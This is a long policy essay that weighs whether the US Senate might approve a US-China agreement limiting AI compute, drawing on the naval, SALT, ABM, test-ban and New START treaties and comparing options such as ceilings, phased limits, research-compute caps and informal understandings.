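In February 1979 FAS predicted that the two countries might tacitly keep to SALT II's limits even if the Senate rejected it, which is roughly what happened. Carter said he would abide by the treaty, and after losing the 1980 election he urged Reagan to do the same (Office of the Historian). Reagan had called for scrapping it, and 64% of Americans agreed with him in a Harris poll that November, but his administration kept to its terms. Both countries largely observed the limits until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022).

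In October 1987, senators voted 55 to 44 to keep alive a proposal that would have forced Reagan to resume observing key parts of the treaty (Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes for Compliance With SALT II* (1987)). Rowny's estimate of the treaty's support in 1979 was also 55 votes, enough to pass an ordinary bill but not to approve a treaty.

A president could not rely on the same fallback for a compute ceiling. Observing SALT II was fairly easy for the United States, which was only 33 launchers and bombers above the final limit when Carter signed. The government owned all of the weapons, so the president could keep to the limit by ordering the armed forces to comply. Companies own most American compute, so the president would need a law to stop them from adding chips. A Senate that had refused to approve the treaty might well refuse to pass that law.

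### How far the comparison with compute holds

Distrust of the president's negotiators would hurt a compute agreement as it hurt SALT II. Polls in 1977 and 1978 found that people's low confidence in American negotiators to protect the country's security influenced their attitudes to SALT more than anything else, including their views on the military balance. Democrats already accuse Trump of bargaining away export controls, and Republicans would probably suspect a Democratic president of wanting to slow AI regardless of what China did.

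A compute agreement would be just as exposed to crises elsewhere. If China blockaded Taiwan or attacked American computer networks, senators would find it very hard to approve a treaty with China, even if it had kept to every limit on chips. A president can reduce this risk only by moving quickly. Carter submitted SALT II in June 1979, and it still slipped into the 1980 election year. To give the Senate as much time before the 2028 election year, Trump would have to submit a treaty by June 2027.

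Bargaining over defence would be similar but more awkward. Carter could promise Byrd the MX missile because SALT II allowed it. Senators might ask for more military AI in return for supporting a compute ceiling, but this would use up some of the compute that the ceiling allowed. If the United States had a ceiling of 5 units and its armed forces used 0.45, doubling their share to win over a hawkish senator would leave companies and other civilian users with 4.1 units instead of 4.55.

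The biggest difference from SALT II is that the United States is clearly ahead in compute. The treaty required the Soviet Union to remove over seven times as many launchers and bombers as the United States, while equal compute ceilings of 5 units would require only the United States to remove chips.

Private ownership of AI compute adds opponents that Carter did not face. SALT II did not reduce the income of cloud companies or retirement funds, and the weapons Carter promised in return for votes meant more work for defence contractors.

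Some senators want to slow AI whichever country is ahead, and that could lead them to vote for a treaty. But McGovern feared nuclear weapons too, and he nearly opposed SALT II because it allowed so many. A ceiling of 9 units for each country would let their combined compute grow from 10 units to 18, so a senator worried about AI could make much the same complaint. The president could answer that without a treaty the United States alone might have 23 units within a year. The senator might still ask for what McGovern wanted, a commitment to lower the limits every year.

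## Cases in which the United States gave up a lead

The Senate has twice approved treaties that gave up an American military advantage. In 1922 it accepted naval parity with Britain by 74 votes to 1, while American shipyards were building what could have become the world's strongest fleet. In 1972 it approved limits on missile defences, a technology in which American engineers were strong, by 88 votes to 2. Before agreeing to these treaties, Warren Harding had called for a big navy and Richard Nixon for nuclear superiority.

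### The fleet the United States did not finish

In 1916 Congress authorised ten battleships and six battle cruisers. President Woodrow Wilson wanted "incomparably the greatest navy in the world", according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. By November 1921 shipyards had finished one battleship and were building the other fifteen ships. The government had spent over $330 million on those fifteen, and some were 60–80% complete, according to Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*.

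Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, surprised the delegates by offering to scrap all fifteen, along with fifteen older battleships. The Spectator (1921) put the American total at 845,740 tons, counting the unfinished ships at their completed size. Hughes asked Britain to give up about 583,000 tons and Japan about 449,000, but only four of the British ships were new.

Britain still had more finished battleships than the United States, so Hughes was offering to give up a lead that the United States expected but did not yet have. If both countries had completed their planned ships and retired the old ones, the American battle fleet would have totaled about 1.1 million tons and the British about 750,000. That lead, roughly 1.5 to 1, would have been far smaller than the present American lead in compute.

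The final treaty set a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. It limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons each of battleships and battle cruisers, and Japan to 315,000 (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). France and Italy got 175,000 each. The United States finished two of its new battleships after all, and it converted two battle cruisers into the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* (Somogyi and Blanton, *The Washington Naval Treaty*, 2022). Walsh counted 30 American ships destroyed, 11 of them unfinished (*The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944*, 1944).

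Harding had not wanted to stop building warships, but the country was in a deep recession and voters wanted less military spending. Senator William Borah, an Idaho Republican, proposed a resolution asking the president to negotiate naval cuts with Britain and Japan, and Congress adopted it overwhelmingly. Harding then made an offer that could benefit him whether or not the two countries accepted. Henry Cabot Lodge, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, expected them to refuse, which would have let Harding blame them and ask Congress to pay for the naval race. They accepted, largely because they could not afford the race. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921, and Japan was spending almost a third of its national budget on its navy.

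The US Navy objected strongly. Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, reports that the Navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers, wanted ceilings of a million tons each for the United States and Britain, nearly twice what Hughes proposed. The board argued that equal fleets would not mean equal sea power, because Britain also had bases around the world and five times as many large merchant ships that it could convert into cruisers. The board "protested in vain". Hughes had found a senior captain on the board, William Pratt, who was willing to help draft the plan.

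The board also opposed a ban on new American fortifications and naval bases in Guam and the Philippines. Japan's navy had wanted 70% of American strength, and Japan accepted 60% in return for the ban. Hughes thought he was giving up little, because he expected Congress to refuse to pay for the bases anyway.

Lodge and Oscar Underwood, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had both signed the treaty as American delegates. Only Joseph France, a Maryland Republican, voted against it. According to *New Treaties*, a press report of the time, he did not want navies to disappear until countries had found ways to remedy international wrongs. That same month the Senate approved the Four-Power Treaty, a promise to consult Britain, France and Japan about disputes in the Pacific, with only four votes to spare, 67 to 27 (U.S. Naval Institute's *Notes on International Affairs from March 5 to April 5*).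 Many senators evidently objected more to a vague commitment to other countries than to losing the ships.

### Equal limits, unequal fleets

The United States soon fell behind the navies it had agreed to equal or exceed. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and other countries built many of them. By January 1929, Britain, Japan, France and Italy had started or funded 400 naval vessels since the conference, while the United States had started or funded 11, according to figures quoted by Walsh, a Massachusetts Democrat who campaigned for a larger navy. Those figures count a small submarine the same as a large cruiser.

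But the United States also had far less tonnage than it was allowed. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to the other types of warship. By the end of 1933, the United States could have had 1,186,000 tons of modern warships under the two treaties, but it had 708,550 tons, or 60%, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1966). Most of its other ships were too old to count as modern.

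Walsh wrote that after the treaty the slogan of leading the world to disarmament had "lulled" the country to sleep. That may be partly true, but the treaty did not stop Congress from paying for the missing ships. In 1932 the Senate passed a bill to build up to the treaty's limits, but the House did not act on it, and Congress did not authorise the ships until 1934. The 1934 law let the president suspend construction to comply with a future agreement, but it did not let him scrap ships already being built, which had been the boldest part of Hughes's offer.

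Even the parity in battleships was doubtful. In 1927 British negotiators revealed that they had been measuring their ships in a different kind of ton. By the American measure, Britain's battle fleet came to about 604,000 tons, and the ratio was closer to 6:5:3. The negotiators had misunderstood each other about the weight of battleships for five years, and the same could easily happen with units of compute.

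Japan resented its smaller share. In 1934 it gave notice that it would not renew the limits, which expired at the end of 1936.

### From superiority to sufficiency

Before the arms talks with Moscow, presidents and congressional leaders firmly supported nuclear superiority. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Sufficiency* (2013), the Kennedy administration even promoted its 1963 test ban to the Senate as a way to reinforce that superiority. In the 1968 campaign Nixon warned of a "gravely serious security gap", though Time considered his use of the missile figures irresponsible.

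A week after Nixon's inauguration, a reporter asked him what superiority meant when each side could already destroy the other. Nixon replied that "sufficiency" was a better term than "superiority" or "parity" (*The President's News Conference*, 1969). He said parity might not prevent a war, because each side might think it could win, but seeking superiority could put the other side in an inferior position and give "great impetus to its own arms race".

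By then the United States had largely lost the superiority Nixon was giving up. According to the U.S. State Department's official history, Nixon was surprised to learn, on taking office, that the Soviet Union had reached rough strategic parity. The United States had kept 1,054 long-range land-based missiles since 1967. During the talks that led to SALT I, the Soviet Union went from around 1,000 to around 1,500, as it added about 200 missiles a year (Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*). The United States could have built more, but Nixon saw no point. In a later report to Congress, reproduced in the University of Groningen's *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*, he predicted that both sides "would almost surely commit the necessary resources to maintain a balance".

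That report defined sufficiency as enough force to deter an attack and to stop anyone from coercing the United States or its allies. Nixon added that American forces should not lead Moscow to think the United States was preparing a disarming first strike. None of these criteria specified a number of missiles, so he could accept a Soviet lead in launchers and point to American leads in warheads and bombers. He also avoided having to defend the word "parity". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), James Cameron's history *The Double Game* shows Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon struggling to reconcile their private views of the arms race with public demands.

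### Limits on missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is designed to shoot down incoming warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union both worried that a country with good defences might strike first, expecting to stop the few missiles the other side had left to fire back. The Soviet Union had a limited system around Moscow. The United States was building two of the twelve planned sites for its own system, Safeguard, to protect missile silos in North Dakota and Montana.

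The ABM Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May 1972, allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each and banned any defence of its whole territory. The two governments reduced this to one site each in 1974. A senior Pentagon official, Kenneth Rush, said Soviet negotiators had been more worried about defences than the Americans, who wanted to limit offensive weapons (Lang (2017), in *SMDC History*). Nixon therefore accepted limits on a technology that Moscow feared in exchange for a freeze on the missiles Moscow was building, which he obtained in SALT I's Interim Agreement.

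Congress's doubts about Safeguard helped the treaty. Senators were closely divided over the system in 1969. In 1972 the administration and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a site to defend Washington, but dropped the idea after Congress and the public opposed it. The treaty mostly ruled out defences that Congress might never have paid for. The two senators who voted against it, James Buckley of New York and James Allen of Alabama, called it "immoral" to give up an available means of protecting Americans.

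The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the SALT I agreements even though, according to their official history, they thought the Soviet Union was gaining strategic advantages. In a film held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, their chairman at the time later said that he had been "deeply concerned" about the imbalance in SALT I but supported it because Nixon had firmly committed himself to new weapons, including the Trident submarine, the MX missile and the B-1 bomber.

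As with the naval treaty, the United States then did not use its full allowance. Safeguard became operational in September 1975, Congress voted almost immediately to close it, and the army dismantled it within months. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. In its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), Kissinger's office had expected critics to complain that those defences were useful against Chinese, British and French missiles, while the United States would get little from its own.

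Opponents of arms control used these outcomes in their arguments. The chairman's account of the imbalance was part of the case against SALT II in 1979, and the Jackson amendment had already made equality the test for that treaty. In 1988 senators voted 81 to 0 for a resolution against new strategic arms agreements until Moscow corrected its violations of the ABM Treaty (Voteview (1988)). The argument that Buckley and Allen lost in 1972 prevailed in December 2001, when President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty to build wider defences.

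### How far the two cases apply to compute

The answers to four questions show how different the position on compute is:

| Question | Navy, 1922 | Nuclear arms, 1969–72 | Compute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the lead eroding? | It was still a plan, and Congress was reluctant to pay for it | Yes in missiles; Congress had doubts about missile defences | No, it is still widening |
| Did Washington fear the rival? | Admirals feared Britain, but few politicians did | Yes | Yes |
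| Who paid for the lead? | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Mostly companies and investors, who expect a profit |
| Did the military consent? | No, and Harding overruled it | Yes, in return for new weapons | Unknown |

Who pays may matter most. Harding and Nixon could both save public money by accepting limits, so people who wanted lower taxes had a reason to side with people who feared war. A limit on compute would not save taxpayers money in this way. The companies' resistance could weaken if investors lost faith in AI, because a company that could no longer raise money for data centres would lose less from a limit. Governments in the recession of 1921 were similarly relieved to stop building battleships.

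Britain is a poor comparison for China. It had been an American ally in the First World War, and Harding accepted equality with it while insisting on a lead of 5 to 3 over Japan, the rival that worried Americans more. The naval treaty is therefore a better precedent for a narrowed lead than for parity. At 5 to 3, a ceiling of 9 units for the United States would allow China 5.4. But Japan demanded limits on American bases in return for accepting the smaller share, and it still abandoned the treaty after twelve years. China might ask for access to American chips in return, and might come to resent its smaller share as much as Japan did.

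Nixon accepted rough parity with the Soviet Union, but he could argue that the Soviets would match whatever the United States built. China currently makes too few chips to do that, so a president who used the same argument would have to explain why the United States should stop when its rival cannot keep up. The argument would become more persuasive if Chinese factories began to catch up, though by then Beijing might demand better terms. Nixon also warned that superiority encourages the other side to build. That warning applies better to China, which is already turning down H200s to develop its own chip industry.

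Military opposition did not stop Harding, but a president today would find it harder to ignore. In 1921 the State and Navy departments made their policies separately, and there were no Joint Chiefs for senators to question. Nixon's method of promising new weapons would be easier to copy than Harding's, as long as those weapons need little compute.

Any gap between legal and actual parity would probably favour the United States this time. Congress left the navy and Safeguard below their treaty limits because it would not pay for more. Under equal compute ceilings, China would be the country below its limit, because it lacks chips rather than money.

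Before the president gave anything up in the two earlier cases, Congress had shown that it was reluctant to pay. It has shown no such reluctance about compute, most of which it does not fund. The closest equivalent to Borah's resolution is the letter that seventeen Democratic senators sent to Trump, but Congress voted overwhelmingly for Borah's resolution.

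## Terms that might win enough votes

A treaty needs terms that both Xi Jinping and the 67th senator can accept. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it "permanently in second place". The Republicans whose votes would decide a treaty probably want to keep export controls and a clear American lead. These demands conflict less than they seem to, because China could be second for the length of an agreement without promising to stay there, and senators could vote for a lead that lasts several years but is not guaranteed to be permanent.

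Goldstein and Salib want Washington to be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring China into a mutual deal. The obvious way to throttle Chinese AI is to restrict its access to chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that ending H200 licences and strictly enforcing controls on smuggling and remote access would double the compute gap in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1. The threat could weaken by 2030, when the same controls could leave a gap of 17:1 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only 5:1 if it grows quickly. A president who wants to bargain with export controls should therefore do it soon.

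The president also has to be able to withdraw any threat he makes. If the Blackwell ban becomes law, Trump could ask Congress for power to suspend it for as long as China keeps to an agreement. Senators who have just accused him of bargaining away export controls would be slow to grant that power.

Pressure alone may not work either, since Beijing has already rejected Amodei's plan to combine a slowdown with tighter chip controls. But Scott Singer, in his discussion with Leicht, says Beijing may change its position as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Martin and Kelly (2026) go further, arguing in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is already the rational choice for each country.

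### Equal ceilings that China cannot yet reach

Equal ceilings of 9 units would give China legal equality at once and leave the United States well ahead for years. A higher ceiling would be easier to approve. With 18 units each, American companies could keep building at the recent rate for almost nine months before they had to stop. After five years, the United States would still lead by 9 to 1 if China added 0.2 units a year, or by 2.5 to 1 if China added 0.2 units in the first year and doubled its additions each year after that.

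Senators could fairly ask what they would get in return. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Caps low enough to have much effect would be 10 to 100 times below the compute used to train frontier models in 2025. Since then, AI agents have begun doing much of the research, which takes a great deal of compute, so a ceiling might slow progress more now. But a ceiling of 18 units, twice what the whole country has today, would hardly slow anything in its first year.

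If China did catch up, the agreement would become harder to police. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a full pause in AI development between a leading country and one six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed research, it would need 12 months to reach the leader. A follower with equal compute would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In Gan's main example, neither country would find the pause worthwhile once the time available to respond fell below 6.89 months. With actual parity, the pause would fail that test from the first day unless inspections became cheaper. The scenario is invented, but it supports a practical objection that a hawkish senator could raise without mentioning superiority.

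### Narrowing the lead in steps

The two governments could instead agree on a schedule. Suppose the American limit stayed at 9 units, while the Chinese limit started at 2 and rose by 1 after each year in which inspectors found no violation. The ratio would start at 4.5 to 1 and reach equality after seven years without a violation.

The United States would give up very little in the early steps. If China adds 0.2 units a year, it will never reach its limit. If its output doubles every year, it will have about 4 units after four years, when its limit would be 6. It will first reach the limit in the fifth year. The schedule would mainly protect the United States against a surge in Chinese production. Supporters could also point out that the American lead may shrink anyway. Rhodium Group expects the gap to fall to 5 to 1 or 3 to 1 by 2030 if Trump takes a more transactional approach to China.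 He would get no limits on Chinese AI in exchange.

Beijing would want chips to fill its allowance. Washington might get around the Blackwell ban by letting Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud companies, as in Rhodium Group's transactional scenario. American officials could monitor the work and cut off access, and the cloud companies would make money. Congress would have to permit this in the AI Overwatch Act, whose current version restricts remote access. China's reluctance to buy H200s also suggests that it would dislike depending on machines that Washington can switch off.

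The harder dispute would be over who decides whether China has complied. Senators would want each step to wait for the president's certification, as they did with New START. Beijing would want each step to happen automatically unless inspectors proved a violation. Under the senators' version, a president who disliked the agreement could hold China at 2 units indefinitely by withholding certification, leaving it in the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib say it will refuse. A joint commission with a deadline might satisfy both sides, although Republicans would object to giving Chinese officials a say.

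### Equal research, unequal deployment

Parrack's case for pacing suggests a limit on research compute alone. A leading American lab has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which he estimates makes its research 1.9 times as fast. Assuming both labs devote the same share of their compute to research, the American lab could match the Chinese lab with about 29% of its current research compute. If it used 57%, it would have twice the Chinese lab's research compute and, on the same relationship, do research about 1.4 times as fast. The rest could go to safety, security and customers.

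Parrack adds that a steadier pace might lose less time than it appears to, because haste also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. He also thinks America's lead is partly illusory as long as China can copy American models or steal their weights, and that pacing would give labs time to improve their security. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American labs slow down, Chinese labs will too, because the models they can copy or steal will be less advanced. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who fear China will win if America paces itself misjudge what Beijing can do.

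If each country were limited to half a unit, the United States would keep its 17-to-1 lead in the compute left for deployment. Senators could tell voters that the country had given up no chips, and companies could use all the compute they have ordered. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months.

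Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States can't. Four Chinese labs of equal size would together have 4 units of compute for every 3.5 at the leading American lab. If the American labs also pooled theirs, the national ratio of 9 to 1 would make them about three times as fast as the Chinese labs, but competition and antitrust law make pooling difficult.

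An equal national limit would make pooling more dangerous. Suppose five American labs divided their country's half-unit equally, while China gave its half-unit to one project. That project would have five times the compute of any American lab and might do research a little over twice as fast. A limit per project would prevent this, but inspectors would then have to decide whether two Chinese labs that share their results count as one project. Congress could instead let American labs do some research jointly, but that would worry antitrust officials, as well as senators who already think these companies are too powerful.

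He also asks what happens if the United States slows down and export controls fail. This is a realistic worry, since Nanos and colleagues found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Suppose failing controls gave China 3 units instead of 1. Under the same research limits, China would have 2.5 units for deployment, and the American lead in deployment would fall from 17:1 to 3.4:1. Research would still be equal if China obeyed the limits, but if China broke them, it would have three times as much hardware to use. Equal research limits therefore depend on export controls almost as much as the American lead does.

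Verification would be the main technical problem. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job, classify it by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In their example, a company cuts its research on new capabilities from 64% of its compute to about 20%. They think auditors could limit errors to about 6% even if companies tried hard to deceive them. The most likely evasions include using computers outside the system and labelling capability research as something else.

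An error of that size would matter much more in the United States than in China. An error of 6% of a country's total compute would be 0.54 units in the United States, more than the entire research allowance, and 0.06 units in China. Beijing could not rule out that American labs were doing twice as much research as they admitted. One scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore has inspectors mostly monitoring the United States. Senators are used to demanding intrusive inspections of a rival, and many would strongly object to a treaty that subjected American companies to most of the inspections.

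Beijing would also have to accept being outnumbered 17 to 1 in deployed AI. In the same scenario, China may receive older American models or a share of the economic gains in return. Washington could provide older models without giving up any chips, though a senator who opposes selling H200s would probably object to giving models away.

### A short agreement or an informal one

Everyone would give up less under a short agreement. In Gan's example, the pause stops being worthwhile after about 19 months because growing computing power lets a country that cheats catch up faster each month. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Recent growth has been slower, and at that rate the pause would stay worthwhile somewhat longer. An 18-month term with a right to renew would suit research limits well. It would also reassure China that second place was temporary and reassure senators that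 the United States could soon leave.

Leaving stored chips out of the count would suit ceilings much less well. Under an 18-month ceiling of 9 units, the United States would forgo about 29 units of growth, based on the recent trend. Companies might keep buying chips and store them until the agreement expired. Chinese inspectors who found warehouses holding three times the permitted compute would reasonably conclude that the United States was preparing to race. If negotiators counted stored chips too, Nvidia would lose most of its American sales for 18 months.

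Easy exit has drawbacks even for research limits. If either country can leave on a month's notice, neither will dismantle much or reveal many secrets. Labs might also prepare during the agreement and train as fast as they could once it ended. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking control, and they want governments to use the time to prepare something more durable. A short agreement without a plan for renewal would lose much of its value.

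A non-binding understanding would be easier still. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither president had to give up a weapon or seek a vote. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* treats the accord as a modest starting point. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged officials to use their AI dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share research. IFP wants the two governments to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify restraint.

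Trump could approve all of this himself. He could also announce matching research limits as a political commitment and ask the labs to observe them. But without a law, one large company could ignore him, and Beijing would depend on the goodwill of American executives as well as the next president. An informal limit would be more useful as a trial. If auditors measured research compute for a year, senators would know whether the measurement error was closer to 6% or 30% before they voted on anything binding.

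### What presidents have paid for consent

President Kennedy had to win over the military before the Senate approved the 1963 test ban, which prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff would support it only with four safeguards: an ambitious programme of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better detection of Soviet violations. Kennedy gave the Senate's leaders written assurances, and the treaty passed by 80 votes to 19. The ban kept fallout out of the air but did little to slow weapons development, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

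To win votes for the New START treaty, President Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear warheads. That total included about $4 billion he added in November 2010, the month before the vote, largely to satisfy Jon Kyl, the Arizona Republican who led the bargaining. Kyl voted no, but Obama had also promised the funding in a letter to four senators, and both Republicans among them, Lamar Alexander and Thad Cochran, voted yes.

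The Senate added a condition that if the money did not arrive, the president would have to report on whether staying in the treaty was still in the national interest. Congress provided less than Obama had planned the next year, but the United States stayed in. As with Henry Kissinger's demand for more defence spending in 1979, none of this required Moscow to change the treaty.

A compute agreement would need the same kind of payments, ones that reassure hawkish senators without giving Beijing a reason to leave. Money to protect American labs from espionage is the most promising. Senators who distrust China would want it, and Beijing could hardly complain in public about measures against theft. Better security would also make cheating less rewarding. In Gan's model, a country six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If fewer ideas spread, a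 secret Chinese programme would take longer to catch up, and Washington would have more time to respond. China would probably fall further behind in the meantime, so Beijing might want more in return.

Spending on inspection would help even more directly. Kennedy similarly promised better detection, and in Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement last almost 32 months instead of about 19. A president could tell hawks that the spending would protect against Chinese cheating and tell doves that it would help the limits last.

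A military exemption is riskier. Suppose each country could keep half a unit of military compute outside the agreement. Under equal ceilings of 9, that would add less than 6% to each side's limit. Under research limits of half a unit, the armed forces could use the exempt chips to develop new models, doubling their country's research compute. To prevent that, the exemption would have to cover only the use of finished models, and inspectors would have great difficulty checking this inside a military site. An exemption without a limit would undo either agreement, since both governments could move chips to the armed forces.

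Senators might also ask for export controls to return automatically if China cheated. This would match Kennedy's readiness to resume nuclear testing, and it need not undo the deal if Beijing knew the trigger in advance. It would work better for rented computing power, which Washington could cut off within hours, than for chips already in China. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had a similar provision for restoring United Nations sanctions, but when Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, China disputed the move's validity. If a president could restore controls on suspicion alone, Beijing would have little reason to comply. But requiring China's agreement to restore them would not reassure hawks.

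The most dangerous concession would be to promise a senator even tighter export controls in exchange for a vote. Kennedy could promise more underground tests because Moscow was free to conduct them too, but tighter export controls would restrict only China.

### How the terms compare

The table lists the terms by how hard they would be to approve in Washington, easiest first. The short agreement covers research compute, and the other research limits would last longer.

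| Terms | Who gains | Who objects | Approval needed | What would break them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding understanding | Both leaders, who can test cooperation cheaply | Officials who fear global governance; people who want firm limits | The president's | A new president or one large lab that ignores it |
| Short research agreement | Labs that want time for safety; senators who want a way out | Beijing, if inspectors mostly visit American sites and learn little in China; labs trying to catch up | A law passed by both houses | Preparations to race when it expires |
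| Lasting research limits | Cloud companies and customers; the leading labs | Beijing, over the gap in deployment; the armed forces, if their research counts | A law passed by both houses, or a treaty and a law | Hidden research or a pooled Chinese project |
| Gradual narrowing | China, if the steps happen; the United States, if Chinese output surges | Hawkish senators, at every step; Nvidia and cloud companies, over the American limit | A treaty or a law with the schedule in it, plus rules for companies | A disputed inspection or a president who withholds certification |
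| Equal ceilings of 9 or more | China, in law; owners of existing chips, who can charge more | Nvidia, cloud companies and senators who demand superiority | A treaty or a law, plus rules for companies | A Chinese demand for Blackwells |

The short research agreement is the most ambitious of these that could plausibly win enough Republican votes soon. If every Democrat voted in favor, ending debate on a bill would take four Republican votes, while a treaty would need eleven. Trump could leave export controls in place and offer money for inspection and laboratory security. Beijing would give up a chance to catch up in research while the United States kept most of the world's chips, so it would probably insist on a fixed end date and on talks before renewal about a schedule for narrowing the compute gap. Senators could agree to the talks without committing to the schedule.
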